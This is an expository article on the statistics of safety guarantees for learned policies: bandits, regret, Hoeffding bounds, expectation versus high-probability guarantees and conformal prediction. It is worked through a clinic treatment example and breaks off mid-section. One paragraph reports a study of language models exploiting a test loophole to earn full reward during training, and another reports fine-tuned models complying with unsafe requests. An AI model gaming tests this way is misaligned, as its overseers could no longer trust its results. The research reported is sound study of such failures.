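# Safety guarantees for policies learned from random data: high probability, at every round, at all times

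## Policies, data and safety limits

A safety guarantee for a learned policy is a mathematical statement about how much harm a decision rule learned from data can do. Most of the theory belongs to bandit theory (repeated choices among options of unknown quality), safe reinforcement learning (choices whose effects carry over into later choices) and sequential statistics (data that arrive one observation at a time). Drug dosing is a common example, but the same mathematics applies to advertising, robots and recommendation systems. The data in all of these depend partly on luck. A different month would have brought different patients, and the same procedure might then have produced a different, perhaps dangerous, rule. A guarantee therefore usually has to involve a probability, unless the procedure never tries anything new, and some ways of including the probability give much weaker guarantees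 than others.

Suppose a clinic has treated one illness for years with a default treatment that is known to harm 2% of patients. A new treatment is more effective, but nobody knows how often it harms patients. The clinic will accept a harm rate of at most 5%. It tries the new treatment on 100 patients, counts how many are harmed, and then decides which treatment to use from then on. We assume that every patient on a given treatment has the same risk of harm, independently of the others. This is idealized, since real patients differ in age, weight and much else. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, makes much the same assumption for a medical trial and also calls it idealized.

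### Policies and the algorithms that return them

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as "give everyone the default" or "give the new treatment to patients under 60 and the default to the rest". *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) uses a diabetes example in which the policy determines how much insulin a person injects before a meal. A policy can also leave the action partly to chance. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions, so choosing each patient's treatment by coin toss is also a policy.

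A learning algorithm takes data and returns a policy. A crude but complete example is a rule the clinic might use, which is to adopt the new treatment if at most 5 of the 100 patients come to harm and otherwise keep the default. The policy is also a rule, but it applies to future patients, while the algorithm applies to the trial results. Murphy (2024) makes the same distinction in *Reinforcement Learning*, where the policy picks actions and the learning algorithm changes the policy, usually on a slower time scale. The clinic can write down its algorithm before the trial starts, but it cannot know at that point which policy the algorithm will return.

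The number of harmed patients in the trial is a random variable, meaning that its value depends on chance. Its expected value is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For 100 patients on the default treatment, the expected number of harmed patients is 100 × 0.02 = 2. The actual number can differ by chance, with a 13% probability that no patient is harmed and a 5% probability that at least five are.

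The harm rate of a policy is the average harm it would cause if the clinic used it unchanged indefinitely. Here a patient either comes to harm or does not, so the harm rate is the probability that the next patient comes to harm. The harm rate of a policy that mixes treatments is the average over the mixture. For example, the default harms 2% of patients, so if the new treatment harmed 8%, choosing between the two by coin toss would have a harm rate of (2% + 8%)/2 = 5%. The safety limit is the highest harm rate that the clinic allows, and a policy is safe if its harm rate is at or below that limit. The default is therefore safe even though it harms some patients.

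Much of the technical literature uses "cost" for what clinicians call harm. In the model in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024), each action produces a noisy reward and a noisy cost, and an action is safe if its expected cost does not exceed a known threshold $\tau$. One of the paper's examples is a drug that relieves a symptom (reward) but should not have too many side effects (cost). *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) points out that most safe-bandit models limit only the expected cost, which can be inadequate when the action also affects how much outcomes vary, as a higher dose may.

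### Learning once and learning round by round

The clinic's plan is offline learning. The clinic collects the data first, chooses a policy once, and keeps it fixed afterwards. In online learning, the clinic would reconsider after every patient and use a sequence of policies, each based on the results so far. Gouverneur and colleagues suggest that drug dosage suits the offline setting better than advertising does. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives two usual reasons for staying offline: new data are expensive to collect, and collecting them can be dangerous. It lists healthcare under both.

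An online learner acts on incomplete knowledge, using every intermediate policy to treat patients. An offline safety guarantee usually covers only the final policy, not what happened to the 100 trial patients.

Online data also differ statistically, because each action determines what the next observation will be about. A clinic that drops the new treatment after one early injury will never find out whether the injury was bad luck. Gouverneur and colleagues note that such data are often neither independent nor identically distributed. Slivkins gives an example in which an algorithm tries an action in rounds 1 and 2, tries it again in round 3 only if both rewards were 0, and never tries it after that. If the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, the true mean is 0.5, but the average the algorithm records has an expected value of about 0.54. The bias comes entirely from letting early results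 decide how many observations to collect.

### Bandits, regret and the default action

The simplest model of learning round by round is the multi-armed bandit. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks one of $K$ actions, or "arms", and sees a reward for that action only. Each action has its own fixed reward distribution, and the learner knows neither the distribution nor its mean. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them wants to find the one that pays best without wasting too many coins on the others. According to Slivkins, the original application was the design of ethical medical trials, which should produce useful data with as little harm to patients as possible. If the learner sees some facts about the patient or customer before picking an action, the problem is a contextual bandit.

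The standard measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by having to learn. If $\mu(a)$ is the mean reward of action $a$, $\mu^*$ is the best mean reward and $a_t$ is the action in round $t$, then

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose the default cures 60% of patients and the new treatment cures 70%. Then each patient on the default adds 0.1 to the regret, and a hundred of them add 10 lost cures. Regret is a random variable because the choice of actions depends on noisy results. Slivkins mostly studies its expected value.

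The clinic's plan (test for a while, then commit) resembles an algorithm that Slivkins calls Explore-first. With a well-chosen test phase, its expected regret grows roughly like $T^{2/3}$. Algorithms that adjust their testing to the results so far reduce this to roughly $\sqrt{T}$. For $T = 10{,}000$ patients, these rates give about 464 and 100, leaving out constants and logarithms.

When there is a safety limit, Pacchiano and colleagues measure regret against the best action that the limit allows. If the new treatment harmed 8% of patients, its extra cures would no longer count, and a clinic that had always used the default would have no regret.

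In this theory, the default treatment is both a point of comparison and a safe action to fall back on. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to improve its website with a bandit algorithm but cannot afford to be down more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Standard algorithms experiment heavily at the start, when they have learned least, so the company returns to its existing website whenever experiments have lost too much revenue. Wu and colleagues first assume that the default's mean reward is known, which is reasonable for something in long use, and then show that having to learn it adds little difficulty. Pacchiano and colleagues go further and call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" in their setting, because the limit applies from the first round, when there are no data to guide the choice. Dragazis and Pacchiano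 do not need this as a separate assumption, but only because their model already includes a safe action, since actions are doses and a dose of zero counts nothing against the limit.

### What 100 patients can show

Suppose 3 of the 100 trial patients come to harm. The observed rate of 3% is well under the limit, but the clinic may have been lucky, and the true harm rate could be higher. The clinic needs an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the data that lies above the true harm rate with a stated probability.

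The simplest tool for this is Hoeffding's inequality. It dates from 1963, and Wassily Hoeffding's collected works reprint the paper as Hoeffding (1994), *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent random variables, each $X_i$ lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$, and $S_n$ is their sum. Then for every $t > 0$

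$$P\big(S_n - E[S_n] \ge t\big) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{V}\right), \qquad V = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - a_i)^2.$$

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that a non-negative random variable is at least $c$ by its expected value divided by $c$. For any $s > 0$, the sum exceeds its expected value by at least $t$ exactly when $e^{s(S_n - E[S_n])}$ is at least $e^{st}$, so the probability of this is at most $e^{-st}$ times the expected value of $e^{s(S_n - E[S_n])}$. Because the $X_i$ are independent, that expected value is a product of one factor per observation, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by $e^{s^2(b_i-a_i)^2/8}$. The total exponent is then $-st + s^2V/8$, which is smallest at $s = 4t/V$, where it equals $-2t^2/V$.

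The same bound holds for deviations in the other direction, which is the direction that should worry the clinic: a true harm rate $p$ well above the observed rate $\hat p$. Each patient contributes 0 or 1, so $V = n$, and with $t = n\varepsilon$ the inequality becomes

$$P(p - \hat p \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability $\delta$ and solving for the margin gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.122$, so the clinic adds 12.2 percentage points to the harm rate it observed. In at least 95% of the trials that could have happened, the resulting number lies above the true harm rate, which is the same in every trial.

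With 3 harmed patients, the bound is 15.2%, about three times the 5% limit. If nobody were harmed, it would still be 12.2%, so the clinic can never show by this calculation that the new treatment is within the limit with only 100 patients. It would need 600 patients, none of them harmed, to get the bound under 5%.

Hoeffding's inequality is too pessimistic about rare harms. If a treatment harmed 5% of patients, the probability that all 100 would be unharmed is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. For the same event, an observed rate 5 points below the true one, Hoeffding's upper bound is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. The inequality uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1, not how the results are distributed, so its margin has to be wide enough for a treatment that harms half its patients, where results vary most. Results vary much less when harms are rare, and sharper bounds take advantage of this.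 Hoeffding's inequality remains popular because it is short and requires few assumptions, but it does require independent observations and a number of patients fixed in advance. A clinic violates the second condition if it checks the bound after every patient and stops as soon as it likes the result.

### What the word "safe" leaves open

A software company might offer the clinic a better learning algorithm and promise that the clinic's treatment policy will be "safe with 95% probability". Before signing anything, the clinic should ask what the 95% is a percentage of. It could refer to patients or to all the trials that chance might have produced, and neither is the same as a promise that the harm rate is acceptable on average over those trials. If the algorithm revises the policy every month, a 95% promise for each month taken alone differs from one for all the months together. The clinic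 should also ask whether good months can offset bad ones, for example whether a month with a harm rate of 8% would count as a breach if it followed a month at 2%.

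## Why a policy learned from data is a random variable

The percentage in such a promise has to refer to something that varies. Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian framework is a way of designing algorithms that keep the probability of an unsafe policy below a chosen level. In their notation, $D$ is the data, $a$ is the learning algorithm, and $a(D)$ is the policy the algorithm returns when given those data. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, the 2019 version of this work, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues state that $D$ is the only source of randomness in their probability statements. The algorithm is a fixed function that assigns a policy to every possible data set. Because the data are random, the policy it returns is random too, just as the sum of two dice is random even though addition is a fixed rule.

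A second function, $g$, gives the true harm rate of a policy. For a fixed policy this is an ordinary number, such as 2% for the clinic's default treatment. The harm rate of the learned policy, $g(a(D))$, is a random variable, even though nothing about the treatments or the algorithm changes from one data set to the next. (Thomas and colleagues shift the scale so that a policy is unsafe when $g$ is above zero. Here $g$ is simply the harm rate, and the clinic's limit is 5%.)

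### The clinic's trial, repeated

The clinic's rule was to adopt the new treatment if at most 5 of 100 trial patients come to harm. Suppose the treatment's true harm rate is 8%, which the clinic does not know. The number of harmed patients $X$ then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability that the clinic adopts the treatment is

$$P(X \le 5) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.08^k\, 0.92^{100-k} \approx 0.18.$$

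So $g(a(D))$ is 8% with probability 0.18 and 2% with probability 0.82. Of every 100 data sets the clinic might have collected, about 18 yield an unsafe policy.

Half of those 18 are trials with exactly five harmed patients, where one more injury would have reversed the decision. Because the rule has a sharp cut-off, a tiny change in the data can move the policy's harm rate from 2% to 8%. Bandit algorithms often have the same property. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) examines whether a repeated trial would produce a similar policy. It traces the instability of some algorithms to steps like "pick the action with the highest estimate", where two nearly equal estimates can swap places.

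The 18% depends on the true harm rate. At 6% the clinic would adopt the treatment in 44% of possible trials, and at 12% in only 1.5%, so the unsafe treatments most likely to be adopted are those slightly above the limit. At 3% the treatment would be safe, but the clinic would still reject it in 8% of possible trials. The clinic cannot know which of these figures applies, because that depends on the harm rate the trial is meant to estimate.

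More complicated policies have no such simple formula, but we can run simulations. Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials of insulin dosing in a detailed simulator of human metabolism. Their standard algorithm used the data to estimate each candidate policy's performance and returned the policy with the best estimate. Although its objective penalized low blood sugar, the algorithm often returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common than the initial policy did.

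Real patients cannot go through a trial 200 times, so a common substitute is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the patients already in the study, with some appearing twice and others not at all. In *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly*, researchers used brain scans of 49 patients with a growth-hormone disorder to build a model that predicts who will respond to a class of drugs. They then rebuilt the model on each of 1,000 bootstrap samples. On average, 26.3% of the new models classified a given patient differently from the original model, and for 6 of the 49 patients, most of them did. A treatment rule based on these predictions would be just as unstable. The sample was small, and more data would normally make the model more stable. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* uses the same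 idea to plan studies. It simulates 1,000 data sets of the intended size, fits a model to each, and measures how widely the models' performance varies.

### Chance inside the algorithm

The clinic's rule always gives the same answer for the same data, but many modern algorithms do not. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and goes through the examples in random order. If $U$ stands for these random choices, the policy is $a(D, U)$. A computer generates $U$ from a starting number called the seed, so two runs on the same data with different seeds can return different policies. To keep the notation short, we can count $U$ as part of $D$.

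Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the random seed used in training affects the safety of language models. They trained two small models further on ordinary questions and answers, with safety-related questions removed. They repeated each training run with five seeds, keeping the data and settings the same, and gave every resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model with about a billion weights fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of roughly 40 requests. A developer who trained the model only once would not have seen this variation.

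The sources of chance inside an algorithm are hard to separate, and the best attempt to do so studies image generators, which have no safety limit. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same kind of network many times and scored its images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard quality measure. The standard deviation of the scores between networks was 0.438 when they varied every source of chance. It was 0.294 when they varied only the starting weights, 0.221 for only the data order, and 0.336 for only the random noise added at each training step. With all three held fixed, small rounding differences between processors still produced different weights, but the standard deviation fell to 0.047.

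If the three sources acted independently and their effects added, they would together give about 0.50, somewhat more than the 0.438 observed. A separate experiment in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) suggests that the sources can also interact. It combined the starting weights from ten seeds with the data orders from the same ten. A seed's original performance barely predicted how well its weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order did with other weights (0.02). Each combination was run only once, but the result is a reason not to look for a "good" set of starting weights and expect it to work everywhere.

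Retraining does not always change much. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared language models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size, and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. But stability on one measure does not guarantee stability on another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs that differed only in the seed always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of answers that lacked the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer therefore cannot rely on the variation in accuracy to learn how much the harm rate varies.

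The training method in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) removes the randomness of training by fixing the starting weights, the data order and the processor operations, so repeated runs on the same data produce exactly the same network. The network still depends on which patients are in the data. If the clinic draws an unlucky sample that leads to an unsafe policy, training again on that sample will produce the same unsafe policy.

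### When earlier policies choose the data

In round-by-round learning, chance also enters through the learner's own earlier actions. Let $A_t$ be the treatment in round $t$ and $Y_t$ its result. The history before round $t$ is

$$H_{t-1} = (A_1, Y_1, \dots, A_{t-1}, Y_{t-1}),$$

and the policy for round $t$ is a function of it, $\pi_t = a_t(H_{t-1})$. This policy picks $A_t$, and the action and its result then become part of the history behind $\pi_{t+1}$.

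Suppose the clinic skips the 100-patient trial and uses the new treatment until it first harms someone, then returns to the default for good. With a harm rate of 8%, the probability that the clinic is still using the new treatment for patient $t$ is $0.92^{t-1}$. For the tenth patient this is 47%. Two clinics with the same rule and the same kind of patients can therefore have different policies by then, because the treatment may have harmed a patient at only one of them.

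Each patient's reaction to a given treatment is still independent of what happened to earlier patients. But which treatment a patient receives, and how many patients end up on each, now depend on earlier results. In our example, if the first injury happens to patient $k$, the clinic records a harm rate of $1/k$ for the new treatment. The expected value of this record is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, 0.92^{k-1} \cdot 0.08 = -\frac{0.08 \ln 0.08}{0.92} \approx 0.22,$$

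nearly three times the true 8%. An early injury leaves a terrible record that no later patients can correct. (The sum assumes an unlimited supply of patients. Stopping after 100 makes practically no difference.)

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) shows that this pattern holds generally under two conditions. The main one is that an algorithm that would choose an option when its average so far is low would also choose it if that average were higher and all else were equal. The other is that when the algorithm does not choose an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. Average rewards then tend to be too low, or, in the clinic's terms, average harms too high. The direction of the error depends on the algorithm's rule, and Slivkins's example in the previous section had the opposite bias because its algorithm collected a third observation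 only after two bad ones.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to such records because the number of results is random. *Replicability is Asymptotically Free in Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) makes the same point about ordinary confidence intervals and adds that a slight change in the first few rewards can alter all the later choices.

The same feedback occurs when a language model learns by trial and error. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which models wrote code and could earn full reward by exploiting a loophole in the tests. A model may rarely find the loophole at first. Once it does, the reward makes it more likely to use the loophole again, so when the habit develops depends partly on what the model happens to try. The researchers ran each of eight training set-ups ten times with different seeds, and recorded the first training step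 at which at least half of the attempts used the loophole. They then compared five runs of each set-up with the other five, and the median step differed between the two groups by 23.5% on average.

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained a simulated race car five times with the same method and a safety limit of 25 on cost. The final costs were 6.7, 20.4, 44.4, 11.2 and 21.4. The mean, 20.8, is within the limit, but one of the five policies is far above it. These are estimates from the last 100 training episodes, and the bad run averaged about 30 over its last ten stages of training, so 44.4 may exaggerate the problem. Tetteh and Fleming also warn that a car can keep its cost low on these tracks by hardly moving, so the four lower costs are not evidence of good driving.

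### Luck in the policy and luck in its results

A fixed policy also has good and bad runs. The default treatment harms 2% of patients on average, but it has a 1.5% probability of harming six or more of the next hundred. The policy is still safe, and such runs even out over time. If an unlucky data set leads to adopting a treatment with an 8% harm rate, the excess harm does not even out, because the policy itself is worse.

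The variance shows the difference. Let $R_m$ be the share of patients who come to harm among the first $m$ patients after the clinic has made its choice, and write $g$ for $g(a(D))$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_m) = \frac{E[g(1-g)]}{m} + \mathrm{Var}(g).$$

The first term comes from chance among the patients and shrinks as $m$ grows, while the second comes from the choice of policy and does not depend on $m$. In the clinic example, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points for 100 patients and 0.17 points for 10,000, while the second alone gives 2.3 points in both cases. After 10,000 patients, the clinic will see a harm rate close to 2% or close to 8%, depending on which treatment it adopted.

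Dufour and colleagues measured both kinds of variation for their image generators. They trained 25 networks and scored ten fresh sets of images from each. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.137 between sets from the same network and 0.438 between networks, 3.2 times as large. Error bars from repeated tests of one network would therefore have missed most of the uncertainty about the score from another training run.

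Noise in the test can also easily be mistaken for an effect of training. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained a robot arm to put a ball in a basket and tested each policy on ten arrangements of the objects. When he tested the same policy twice, the scores differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average. Four versions of one type of policy, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, scored 3, 9, 3 and 6, more variation than he would expect from the test alone. For two other types, he could not detect differences between seeds beyond the noise, though ten attempts per policy would reveal only large differences.

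A safety guarantee has to separate the randomness in running a policy from the randomness in learning it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in its definition of safety. A policy's cost, averaged over the starting situation and the random disturbances during use, has to stay within the limit, and a separate probability covers the randomness of learning. Because the limit applies to the average, an individual run of a safe policy can still exceed it.

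### The objection that there is only one policy

A developer might reply that she has one data set and one trained policy, so nothing about the policy is random. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* makes a careful version of this argument. It evaluates a classifier that was trained once, with seeds that were not recorded. The paper argues that its counts of which errors the system caught are still exact for that classifier, and that more training runs would only show whether similar classifiers do equally well.

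It is true that once the data are in, the policy and its harm rate are fixed. But the brain-tumour researchers could count the classifier's errors because they already had its outputs and the right answers. The clinic has only the trial data, and it wants to know about patients who have not arrived yet. Four injuries in 100 patients could occur whether the true harm rate is 3% or 8%, so the clinic can't tell from the trial which it is. But it can study in advance how often its rule would go wrong for each possible harm rate, as we did above.

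The randomness is easier to see from the position of a regulator who approves the algorithm. If 1,000 clinics each tested the 8% treatment on 100 of their own patients and followed the same rule, about 180 of them would adopt the treatment. Each clinic would have one definite policy, but the regulator would be responsible for about 180 unsafe ones. It is harder to say what a single clinic can conclude about its own policy from a guarantee about the rule.

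Training several policies and keeping the one that tests best does not avoid the problem. The developer still ends up with one policy, her algorithm now includes the selection, and the selected policy may have scored best by luck. To know how often she would end up with an unsafe policy, she would have to repeat the whole procedure on new data, including the selection.

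## Guarantees in expectation and guarantees with high probability

The learned policy's harm rate, $g(a(D))$, is random, so we cannot compare it directly with the 5% limit before the trial. We can instead compare its average over all possible data sets with the limit, or calculate the probability that the data lead to a policy whose harm rate exceeds the limit.

Let $\tau$ be the safety limit. A guarantee in expectation is the inequality

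$$E[g(a(D))] \le \tau,$$

and a high-probability guarantee with failure probability $\delta$ is

$$P\big(g(a(D)) \le \tau\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The clinic does not know the new treatment's harm rate, so in either case the inequality has to hold whatever that rate is.

The clinic's rule adopts the new treatment if at most 5 of 100 trial patients come to harm. If the treatment harms 8% of patients, the expected harm rate of the learned policy is 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 2%, or about 3.1%, well within the limit. The rule meets the guarantee in expectation for every harm rate the treatment could have, because the policy's expected harm rate is at most about 3.9%, reached when the treatment's harm rate is slightly above the limit. But the probability of learning an unsafe policy is 18% if the treatment harms 8% of patients, and almost 62% if it harms just over 5%.

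The 3.1% is an average over trials, and neither treatment has that harm rate. The average is low because the default's harm rate, 2%, is far below the limit, so the trials that end with the default offset those that end with the new treatment.

A guarantee in expectation can be hard to recognize because it may be stated as a probability. The expected harm rate equals the probability, calculated before the trial, that a patient treated afterwards is harmed. So "the next patient will be unharmed with probability at least 95%" is a guarantee in expectation if the probability accounts for the randomness in both the trial and the patient.

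### Converting one guarantee into the other

An expected value does limit the probability of a bad result, through Markov's inequality. Dividing 3.1% by 8% gives an upper bound of 38% on the probability that the policy's harm rate is 8% or more, about twice the true 18%. For a harm rate of 5% or more, the bound is 62%. If the clinic knew only that the expected harm rate was at most 5%, the bound would be 5%/5% = 100%, which is uninformative. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 5% this way, the clinic would need an expected harm rate of at most 0.25%, but even its default has a harm rate of 2%.

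Knowing a lower limit on the harm rate gives a tighter bound. If the new treatment is unsafe, no policy open to the clinic has a harm rate below 2%, so Markov's inequality also applies to the excess over 2%. The expected excess is 1.08 percentage points, so the probability of a 6-point excess is at most 1.08/6, or 18%. This bound equals the true probability because the excess is always either 0 or 6 points. No conversion that uses only the mean and a lower limit can do better in general, because a two-valued random variable of this kind is always consistent with that information.

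The other direction is much easier, because a harm rate cannot exceed 100%. If the policy is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, then even if every failure harmed every patient,

$$E[g(a(D))] \le (1-\delta)\,\tau + \delta \cdot 1 \le \tau + \delta.$$

The conversion therefore raises the bound by at most $\delta$, which can be large relative to the limit. With $\tau$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the bound is 9.75%, so a policy that is safe with 95% probability may still exceed the 5% limit in expectation. To guarantee both, the algorithm has to use a stricter limit, $\tau' = (\tau-\delta)/(1-\delta)$. With $\tau$ still at 5%, this is 4.04% for $\delta$ = 1% and zero for $\delta$ = 5%, so the failure probability has to be well below the limit for the conversion to be useful.

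Wu and colleagues use the same formula for their company's 10% limit on lost revenue. They set $\delta = 1/n$ for $n$ rounds and count a failure as a total loss of revenue. For 10,000 rounds, this tightens the limit from 10% to 9.99%. The confidence bounds become somewhat wider, because $\log(1/\delta)$ is now $\log n$, but the regret grows at essentially the same rate. The conversion would fail if losses had no upper limit, because an event of probability $\delta$ could then add any amount to the expected loss.

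### An optimal average with rare disasters

The clinic's rule is crude, unlike the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which learns a classification rule from examples and has been proved optimal in expectation. Manfred Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the gap disappears for this algorithm.

The learner knows a class of rules that contains the true rule, and each rule in the class labels every point 0 or 1. It sees the correct labels of $n$ random points and has to label a new one. The algorithm lists every way that rules in the class could label the $n+1$ points, and it joins two labellings by an edge if they differ at a single point. If the known labels don't determine the new label, exactly two labellings remain, joined by an edge. The algorithm has given each edge a direction in advance and picks the labelling that the edge points to.

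Any of the $n+1$ points is equally likely to be the new one. The algorithm errs only if the edge for that point leads away from the true labelling, so the expected error is the number of such edges divided by $n+1$. We can always choose the directions so that this number is at most $d$, the VC dimension of the class (the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way). The expected error is then at most $d/(n+1)$, which is close to the best possible. But the argument averages over which point is the new one, so it does not show whether the errors are spread evenly over training sets or concentrated in a few.

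Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, refuted the conjecture by concentrating the algorithm's errors on a small fraction of training sets. Their simplest example has $2n$ equally likely points. Each rule labels at most one point 1, and the true rule labels every point 0. They use an error-correcting code to select at least a $1/(2n+1)$ fraction of the possible training sets, chosen so that no two can become the same set of $n+1$ points when one point is added to each. They can then direct the edges for every selected set, without conflicts, so that the algorithm wrongly predicts 1 at every unseen point. With $n = 100$ distinct training points, the expected error is still below 1%, but about one training set in 200 yields a classifier that is wrong on half of all points.

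Their general theorem covers most classes of practical interest. For these classes, Markov's inequality gives an error bound of about $d/(n\delta)$, and one can prove essentially nothing better that holds for every version of the algorithm. The best learning algorithms achieve an error of about $d/n + \ln(1/\delta)/n$. For $d = 10$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta$ = 1%, ignoring constants, the first expression is 10% and the second is 0.15%.

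Other versions of the same algorithm achieve the better bound for some classes. Two versions can therefore have the same guarantee in expectation, up to a constant, but very different worst cases, and a user could not tell which is which from that guarantee alone.

A standard way to turn a guarantee in expectation into one with high probability is what Aden-Ali and colleagues call confidence boosting. The learner divides the data into about $\log(1/\delta)$ parts, learns a classifier from each, and picks the best. By Markov's inequality, each classifier has at least a 50% chance of an error no more than twice the expected value, so the probability that five independent classifiers all exceed that level is at most 1/32, or about 3%. But each classifier learns from only a fifth of the data, so the error in the example above would be about 0.46%, again without constants. The argument can also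 fail when labels are noisy. Theorists then usually measure how much worse a classifier is than the best rule in the class, and because that difference can be negative, Markov's inequality does not apply.

### Low expected regret with a heavy tail

The one-inclusion example needed a deliberately bad choice of directions. In bandit problems, the gap arises from good design. For many families of reward distributions, the lowest possible expected regret grows like $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, and several standard algorithms achieve it. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that in most such families every algorithm that does so has a regret distribution with a very heavy tail:

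$$P(R(T) > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for $x$ from a small power of $T$ up to a fixed fraction of $T$. (The symbol $\approx$ here means that the logarithms of the two sides agree for large $T$.) Markov's inequality allows a probability of about $\log T/T$ for a regret proportional to $T$, and the actual probability is nearly that large.

A tail of exactly $1/x$ is about as heavy as the expected value allows. The expected value of a non-negative random variable is the area under its tail probabilities, and the area under $1/x$ from 1 to $T$ is $\ln T$. Regrets between 10 and 100 therefore add as much to the expected value as regrets between 1,000 and 10,000. Large regrets dominate the expected squared regret, which grows roughly at least as fast as $T$. For 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, that is 10,000, compared with about 85 for the $(\log T)^2$ growth one might have expected.

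Fan and Glynn also show how the large regrets arise. The best action yields low rewards by chance in its first few trials, so the algorithm underestimates it and rarely tries it again. An algorithm tuned to minimize expected regret explores only as much as that goal requires, which leaves few chances to correct the early estimate. If it explores twice as much, the probability of a regret above $x$ falls to about $1/x^2$ or less. A regret above 1,000 then has a probability of about one in a million instead of one in a thousand, but expected regret is higher.

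Regret measures lost reward, not harm, so these results are not directly about safety limits. But they mean that an algorithm's rank by expected performance is a poor guide to how often it fails badly, and can even be misleading.

### Ninety percent coverage, on average

Conformal prediction is a widely used method for adding a margin of error to any model's predictions. For each new case it returns a set of possible answers, typically with the goal that the set contains the true answer 90% of the time. The method uses calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training, and scores each one by how far off the model was. For a 90% goal and 100 calibration cases, the threshold is the 91st smallest score. For a new case, the method returns every answer whose score would be at or below that threshold.

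If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 101. It is therefore at or below the threshold with probability 91/101, just over 90%. This guarantee needs no assumptions about the model and holds for any number of calibration cases, but the probability is an average over calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the long-run coverage with one fixed calibration set will differ from this average.

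If no scores are tied, that coverage has exactly the same distribution as the 91st smallest of 100 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the general form. For 100 calibration cases, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so about 45% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, and 5.5% give less than 85%. If the safety limit were a 10% miss rate, nearly half of all users would have an unsafe predictor, even though the guarantee in expectation holds.

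The shortfalls are mild and shrink as the data grow. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) shows that this common version of the method also guarantees somewhat lower coverage with high probability. Users can also choose the high-probability guarantee from the start. With 100 cases, taking the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st gives at least 90% coverage with about 98% probability. Average coverage then rises to 95%, so the sets of answers are larger and less informative.

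Calibration data can be scarce even when the full data set is large. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) considers models that replace computationally demanding simulations in aircraft design. Engineers may want a separate margin of error for each region of the aircraft, and some regions contribute very few data points. A guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets is then a poor guide to the one predictor they will use, so the paper proposes a guarantee for that single predictor.

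### What two conformal policy methods guarantee

In 2026 two papers applied conformal methods to choosing a policy. Both offer safety guarantees that hold in expectation for a finite amount of data.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a safe policy and a policy optimized for reward. They cap the optimized policy's probability for each action at $\beta$ times the safe policy's, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy gives the new treatment to 5% of patients, the optimized policy gives it to 50%, and $\beta$ = 2. The cap reduces 50% to 10% and leaves the default at 50%, so after rescaling about 17% of patients get the new treatment. A small $\beta$ keeps the result close to the safe policy, and a large one leaves the optimized policy nearly unchanged.

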